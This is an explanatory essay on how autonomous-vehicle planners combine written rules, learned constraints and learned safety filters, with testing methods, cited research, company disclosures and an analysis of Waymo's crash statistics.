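Developers should separately measure the share of time in which the planner has no permitted trajectory. A rulebook reduces this share but can't eliminate it, since a car may have no safe option left when another driver has just cut in front of it. To find the cause, developers can relax the rules one at a time, then in pairs, until a trajectory becomes available. If relaxing the solid-line rule alone makes one available, the rules conflicted. If the planner finds a permitted trajectory only when given a finer set of candidates, the fault was in its search. Developers should also record what the car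 did next, including any stop in a motorway lane.

Ordinary recordings contain few sensing failures, so developers add them deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. Useful faults for a rule layer include:

- deleting a detected pedestrian for one second
- moving the car ahead 10 metres further away
- freezing the description of the scene for 0.3 seconds
- returning a false answer from a remote assistant while the cameras still show an extended stop arm
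- reducing the braking that the road allows.

For each fault, developers increase the size or duration until harm begins, which shows how much error the rules can absorb.

Faults also have to be tested together, because a car can pass tests that inject one fault at a time and still crash when two occur at once. In the example with the 10-metre distance error, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only about 19 metres, so the true gap of 29 metres is enough. If the road limits braking to 6 m/s² but the distance is correct, the car is also safe, because the rule assumed 6 m/s². With both conditions at once, it crashes at 11 m/s.

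Developers can check the test scenes in a similar way, by deliberately deleting a rule or reversing a ranking and running every scene again. If deleting the school-bus rule changes no results, the scenes could not have revealed that the rule was missing.

### Repairing a rule and repairing a learned cost

An error in a written rule is usually easier to find than the same error in a learned cost. Koopman and colleagues found the flaw in the RSS distance formula by working through its mathematics, without any driving. Le Large and colleagues traced a weak emergency stop to one braking value and corrected it without retraining either planner. Software can also search a formal rule for a counterexample, a situation that satisfies the rule and still ends in a crash.

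If the same mistake is in a learned cost, developers have to infer it from the planner's behavior, which may differ between two similar scenes. They can then add better demonstrations or change the training loss, but retraining can change how the planner ranks trajectories in scenes that were fine before, so they have to rerun the whole test set.

This advantage shrinks when the error is an omission. Reading four correct rules won't remind a reviewer that a rule about school buses is missing. A learned planner may even do better here if enough of the drivers in its training data stopped for school buses, because nobody had to think of the rule in advance.

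Written rules also depend on parts of the software that aren't usually considered rules. Waymo's features for keeping clear of priority vehicles did no known harm at school buses until the company changed its prediction method. If those priorities were written down, their text would have been the same before and after the release, so reviewing it would not have revealed the problem. Engineers therefore have to rerun the tests whenever prediction or sensing changes. They also have to test rules in combination, because a layer with 20 rules has 190 pairs that might conflict.

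## Choosing between fixed rules, learned rules and none

Testing 190 pairs of rules is a lot of work, and it won't reveal rules nobody thought to write. Some researchers therefore learn the constraints, as well as the driving style, from recorded driving. Others learn a safety filter in simulation, apply rules only during training, or leave both safety and style to a single learned system.

### Learning the constraint from recordings

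Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, reversed the usual division of labour. They worked at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and thought a cost for smooth driving was fairly easy to write by hand. The constraints were harder, because the right limit depends on the scene. A planner that must keep a fixed distance from parked cars manages on most streets but finds no way through a narrow one. They therefore wrote the cost and learned the constraint, in four steps:

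1. Train a network to compress and then rebuild snapshots of recorded traffic. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error shows how unlike human driving a scene is.
2. For each recorded moment, generate 91 candidate trajectories from seven sideways positions and 13 speeds. Discard any that the current constraint forbids, and take the one with the lowest cost.
3. Label what the human did as allowed. Label the planner's choice as forbidden if it is too unlike the recordings.
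4. Train the constraint on these labels, then go back to step 2.

The planner starts with no constraints and an objective that favours low jerk and a speed near the limit. It may then plan a path straight through a slower car ahead, because that path is fast and smooth. No recorded driver did this, so the method adds a constraint that forbids it. After enough rounds of this process, the planner's choices should resemble those of the human drivers.

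The recordings came from ordinary traffic on US Highway 101. In tests, 0.5% of the plans led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In 1.6% of cases the constraint rejected every candidate. These are good results for a constraint with no written rule about collisions, but one collision in 200 plans is far too many for a final safety check. The tests also covered only one plan at a time, and the other vehicles did not react.

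Step 3 brings human habits back in because it labels everything the recorded drivers did as allowed. If many of them followed 24 metres behind the car ahead at 30 m/s, the learned constraint will permit that gap. It may forbid a 5-metre gap, but only because few drivers leave one. The constraint and a style cost learned from the same drivers would have the same faults, so neither could correct the other.

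A constraint that requires plans to resemble the recordings can also work poorly in rare situations. Emergency braking is unusual, so the constraint may reject it when the ego vehicle needs it.

Even with data from careful drivers, the engineers' choices would limit what the constraint can learn. Each snapshot covers 64 metres of road centred on the ego vehicle, so it extends only 32 metres ahead. A car 40 metres ahead is outside the image, and the constraint cannot distinguish that gap from an empty road. It therefore could not enforce even the 39-metre rule, the most lenient of the minimum gaps used earlier for testing at 30 m/s. This misspecification matters less in slow rush-hour traffic, but reviewers could easily miss it because few would check the image size for a limit on following distance.

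### A learned constraint beside written limits

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, combined a learned constraint with written ones. (Their system is unrelated to Motional's DriveIRL.) They gave every step from one moment to the next a score φ, which is zero for perfectly typical human driving and rises as the step becomes less typical:

P(next state) ∝ exp(−φ)

The planner may take only steps with φ of 0.05 or less. Since exp(−0.05) is 0.95, each step must be at least 95% as likely as a perfectly typical one. The written limits are a maximum speed of 13.9 m/s, a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 10 metres to the vehicle in front. At 13.9 m/s, that gap is a headway of 0.72 seconds, which is shorter than the tailgater's 0.8.

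Geng and colleagues learned φ from recordings of an urban junction and tested the planner on recordings of a roundabout and a motorway:

| Constraint | Violations, roundabout | Violations, motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Learned limit on φ | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Collision constraint (10-metre gap) | 4.70% | 4.58% |
| Speed limit | 3.34% | 3.62% |

The zero in the first row shows only that the planner satisfied its own learned constraint. The paper presents it as evidence that the constraint carries over to new kinds of road. But every step that broke the 10-metre rule also satisfied the constraint, so the constraint did not stop the ego vehicle from getting too close.

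The failures of the written limits are surprising, since the planner was supposed to enforce them, and they show that writing a limit as a hard constraint doesn't guarantee it will hold. The solver may have caused the gap violations. Convex optimisation works on permitted regions without holes or dents, and a rule to stay 10 metres away from a car cuts a hole around that car.

### Learning the filter and adjusting its margin

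A learned filter doesn't have to copy people. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) trained a network in simulation to give each action a safety value. The value is positive if the vehicle can still avoid failure by driving as safely as possible after the action, and negative if it can't. The training used the distance to the nearest obstacle and no human demonstrations, so the filter can't have learned tailgating from people.

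Filters of this kind usually hand control to a learned backup policy when the value of the planner's command falls below a fixed threshold. But the network makes its worst errors in situations that were rare in training, and a fixed threshold makes no allowance for them. Huriot and colleagues adjust the margin as the vehicle moves:

1. The network predicts the safety value of the planned command.
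2. After the step, the filter recalculates the value from the new observation. The difference shows how far the prediction was too optimistic.
3. The filter keeps a record of these errors and sets a margin large enough to cover most of them, for example 80%.
4. The next command must clear the threshold even after the filter subtracts the margin. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.
5. If the latest error exceeded the margin, the filter aims to cover a larger share of errors. If not, it aims to cover a slightly smaller share.

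Suppose the predicted value is 5, the margin is 2 and the threshold is about 0.1. The cautious estimate is 3, so the planner keeps control. If a run of bad predictions raises the margin to 6, the cautious estimate becomes −1 and the backup policy takes over.

Step 5 uses a method called adaptive conformal inference. With the settings in one of the experiments, an error beyond the margin raises the share to cover by 4 percentage points, and a step without one lowers it by 1 point. These changes balance when one step in five has an error beyond the margin. This guarantees that, in the long run, the prediction will be too optimistic by more than the margin in no more than 20% of steps, regardless of how accurate the network is.

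That is much weaker than the RSS guarantee, which covers every moment as long as its assumptions hold. At ten checks a second, a 20% rate allows an average of two errors a second, and they may all fall in one dangerous minute. The average also takes time to settle, so if the target share starts at 80%, the error rate can differ from 20% by up to 17 percentage points after ten seconds and 1.7 points after 100 seconds. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, and they do not certify that the backup policy is safe.

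In one test, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adjusted margin, 40% error target | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Adjusted margin, 10% error target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

Adjusting the margin made the filter much safer with little further loss of performance, but all the filters kept the car from reaching most of its goals. "Unsafe" here means that the learned safety value was negative. The same network is therefore used both to control the filter and to evaluate its results, so a hazard missing from its safety estimates would count as safe. The misspecification has moved again, this time to the definition of failure and the situations in the training data.

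### Rules that act only in training

A developer can also use rules to train the planner and then let it drive without them. In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024) labeled every candidate trajectory 0 if it led to a collision, left the map, or kept the ego vehicle standing for too long when a safe way forward existed. They labeled the candidate closest to the human's trajectory 1 and left the rest unlabeled.

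A network learns from these labels to give each trajectory a value c between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies it into the formula used for inverse reinforcement learning:

P(trajectory) = c × exp(r) / sum of c × exp(r) over all candidates

In the three-candidate example, if the network gives the 0.8-second gap a c of 0.2 and the others 1, the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.28, 0.52 and 0.19, making the 1.6-second gap the most probable. If the c for the 0.8-second gap is 0.5 instead, that gap remains the most probable.

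Multiplying by c has the same effect as adding log c to the reward. The learned constraint is therefore one more penalty, which a trajectory with a high enough reward can outweigh. A c of 0.01, for example, is a penalty of 4.6. The constraint is also not trained to penalize ordinary tailgating, because a short gap seldom leads to a collision in the recordings and a tailgating driver's own trajectory is labeled 1.

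At junctions without traffic lights, the collision labels alone reduced the share of simulated drives with a collision from 29.6% to 22.9%. In motorway traffic jams, all three kinds of label together reduced it from 36.9% to 27.1%. The planner was weak to begin with and still crashed in more than a fifth of the drives. SafetyNet's run-time layer prevented 95% of another weak planner's collisions, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

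Training without a run-time check avoids some of the problems of fixed rules. No filter intervenes to brake abruptly, and the planner can depart from a rule in a scene where the rule is wrong. But a mistake in the rule is as hard to find and fix as one in any other learned cost.

### What companies have disclosed

Companies rarely publish enough to show exactly where their systems fall among these options. Mobileye has published the most about its rules, including the RSS formulas and proofs, which allowed outsiders to find an error in one of them. According to Mobileye, a 2019 Chinese industry standard takes its definitions of a safe distance, a dangerous situation and a proper response from RSS.

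In *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023), Mobileye says it believes that a vehicle following the five rules "will never cause an accident". The RSS theorem supports this only under its assumptions and RSS's own definition of responsibility. The same post suggests that one country might require longer gaps while another puts smooth traffic first, so Mobileye treats the numbers in the rules as a policy choice.

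Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the United States, has described a design similar to a learned driving style under written rules. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) explains that the software proposes many trajectories, ranks them and follows the best. It learns the ranking mainly from expert drivers, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers add "invariants", properties that must hold throughout the drive, such as staying on the roadway. Aurora also lists stopping at red lights as an invariant.

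Bagnell argues for writing these rules to handle rare events. Few expert drivers have met a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, so demonstrations may be missing or may show the expert making a mistake. Engineers can write a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" only if the software explicitly represents the roadway, which a network that turns camera images directly into steering may not do. Aurora reports that it has also built and tested fully end-to-end driving.

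This account is now more than two years old. Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes* (2026) shows that Aurora still uses the name "Verifiable AI", but in reference to building maps. The article doesn't confirm that the invariants still work as they did in 2024.

NVIDIA says the classical stack beside its end-to-end one adds "redundancy and safety guardrails", but doesn't explain when the classical stack intervenes. According to TechDefused's *Nvidia at CES*, a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses which stack is active. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists the evaluator. If TechDefused is right, this is a simplex architecture, and its safety depends on when the evaluator switches stacks. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the software assists a human driver who remains responsible, so the car's record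 won't show how the two stacks would perform without a driver's supervision.

Waymo's design is harder to classify. In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls its onboard validation layer a "hard backstop", but also says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The physical and legal limits may be fixed while learned software judges whether a trajectory breaks them. The post doesn't list the limits or explain how the two parts work together.

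Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but it wrote in its earlier post that the part of its model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, a single error could both produce a bad trajectory and get it approved.

The earlier post also says that Waymo once relied heavily on manual driving for training data, but its driverless miles now far exceed its manual ones. A learned "Critic" flags poor driving in those driverless miles, and software generates better alternatives to train on. This should weaken habits copied from people, and it makes the Critic's standards more important. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Yet the Critic and the driving software both derive from the same foundation model, so they may miss some of the same problems.

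### Tesla's case against written values

*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces a post in which Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argues that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. His example is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but in this scene the car could see far enough ahead. Teslarati quotes him as calling such choices "mini-trolley problems".

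In the puddle example, a rule against ever entering the oncoming lane would be wrong, and nobody could list every case in which a driver should prefer the puddle. Choosing when to brake for an obstacle is a similar problem, because braking early loses time, braking late is uncomfortable, and the best compromise changes with speed.

But the puddle example contains both a preference and a limit, and only the preference is hard to write as a rule. Suppose passing the puddle takes 5 seconds at 10 m/s, and oncoming cars may travel at 15 m/s. The two vehicles close 125 metres in that time, so the ego vehicle needs at least 125 metres of clear road before it moves over. A rule layer could enforce that distance, while the planner uses the learned cost to determine whether avoiding the puddle is worth moving over.

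Elluswamy also argues that robots trained on human data learn "values that are aligned with what humans value". That holds for the puddle, where most people would choose sensibly, but it is a poor argument for stop signs, since by his figure only 0.5% of the drivers in Tesla's data stopped completely.

Waymo draws the opposite conclusion from its experience. Its vice president of onboard software told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car has no refresh button. Axios judged that Waymo's experience strengthens this argument but does not settle the debate.

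### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest published record for a driverless system with a run-time check. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer over the same distance. There were also 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

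The comparison is a careful one. It counts every crash whoever was at fault, and it weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82% with no correction at all. In an outside analysis of about 50 million driverless miles, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reached the same general conclusion. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

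This is strong evidence that the whole system is safer than the average human driver on city streets. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison excludes freeways. The system has not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

The record can't show how much of the improvement came from the validation layer. The layer would be a minor addition if the learned driver alone would have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and the layer prevented one in six of them. It would be essential if the learned driver alone would have 6.7, far more than human drivers have, and the layer prevented nine in ten. The rate would be about 0.67 in both cases.

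Other parts of the system complicate the question further. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, are designed to obey the speed limit, and can ask a remote assistant for help. The record also combines many software releases. To separate the layers' effects, Waymo would have to publish simulations of the same scenes with the validation layer on and off, as Motional did for DriveIRL's filter.

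The breakdown by type of crash gives a few hints:

| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, even though a minimum gap is meant to prevent them. One explanation is that they include crashes in which another car hit the Waymo from behind. The average human-driven car hits the car ahead about as often as it is hit from behind, so about 85 of the 169 benchmark crashes would be hits from behind. Waymo's 88 crashes could mean that its cars almost never hit the car ahead and are hit from behind about as often as average, or that they sometimes follow too closely but give other drivers fewer reasons to hit them. The totals by crash type don't show which.

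Crash records also omit bad driving that injures nobody. For example, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes without any reported injury, so these failures don't appear in the injury figures.

### Conditions that favour each choice

A fixed rule is the best choice when the hazard is severe, rare in recordings and easy to define in terms the software can detect. Red lights, wrong-way vehicles and minimum gaps qualify. The developer must also be able to justify the numbers in the rule and keep retesting it.

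Learned constraints suit limits that vary with the scene and that careful drivers usually judge well, such as how much room to leave beside parked cars. The recordings should come from drivers chosen because they drive carefully, and should be separate from those used to learn the style cost. The safest design lets a learned constraint only tighten a fixed rule, so that a bad habit in the recordings can't widen the set of permitted trajectories. The planner will then run out of permitted trajectories more often, so it needs a good fallback.

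A learned filter makes sense when the situation is too complex for a formula, for instance when the input is a camera image, and when a simulator can reliably detect failure. Its guarantee holds only on average, so a fixed final check should follow it. The filter could replace that check only where an occasional failure does little harm.

Using a rule only in training, without enforcing it on the road, works well when the planner should sometimes break the rule. For example, a good driver usually keeps to the lane but moves over for an obstacle. Failures should also be mild, and frequent enough for the developer to notice and correct them.

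A developer can reasonably omit a separate safety layer only if it can measure the whole system's failure rate directly. This is feasible for injury crashes, since about 0.8 million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that a system beats Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. For serious injuries, where the benchmark is 0.21, the same test would take about 14 million miles. The miles must be driverless because a supervising driver prevents some of the crashes being counted, and the developer may have to restart the count after a major software change.
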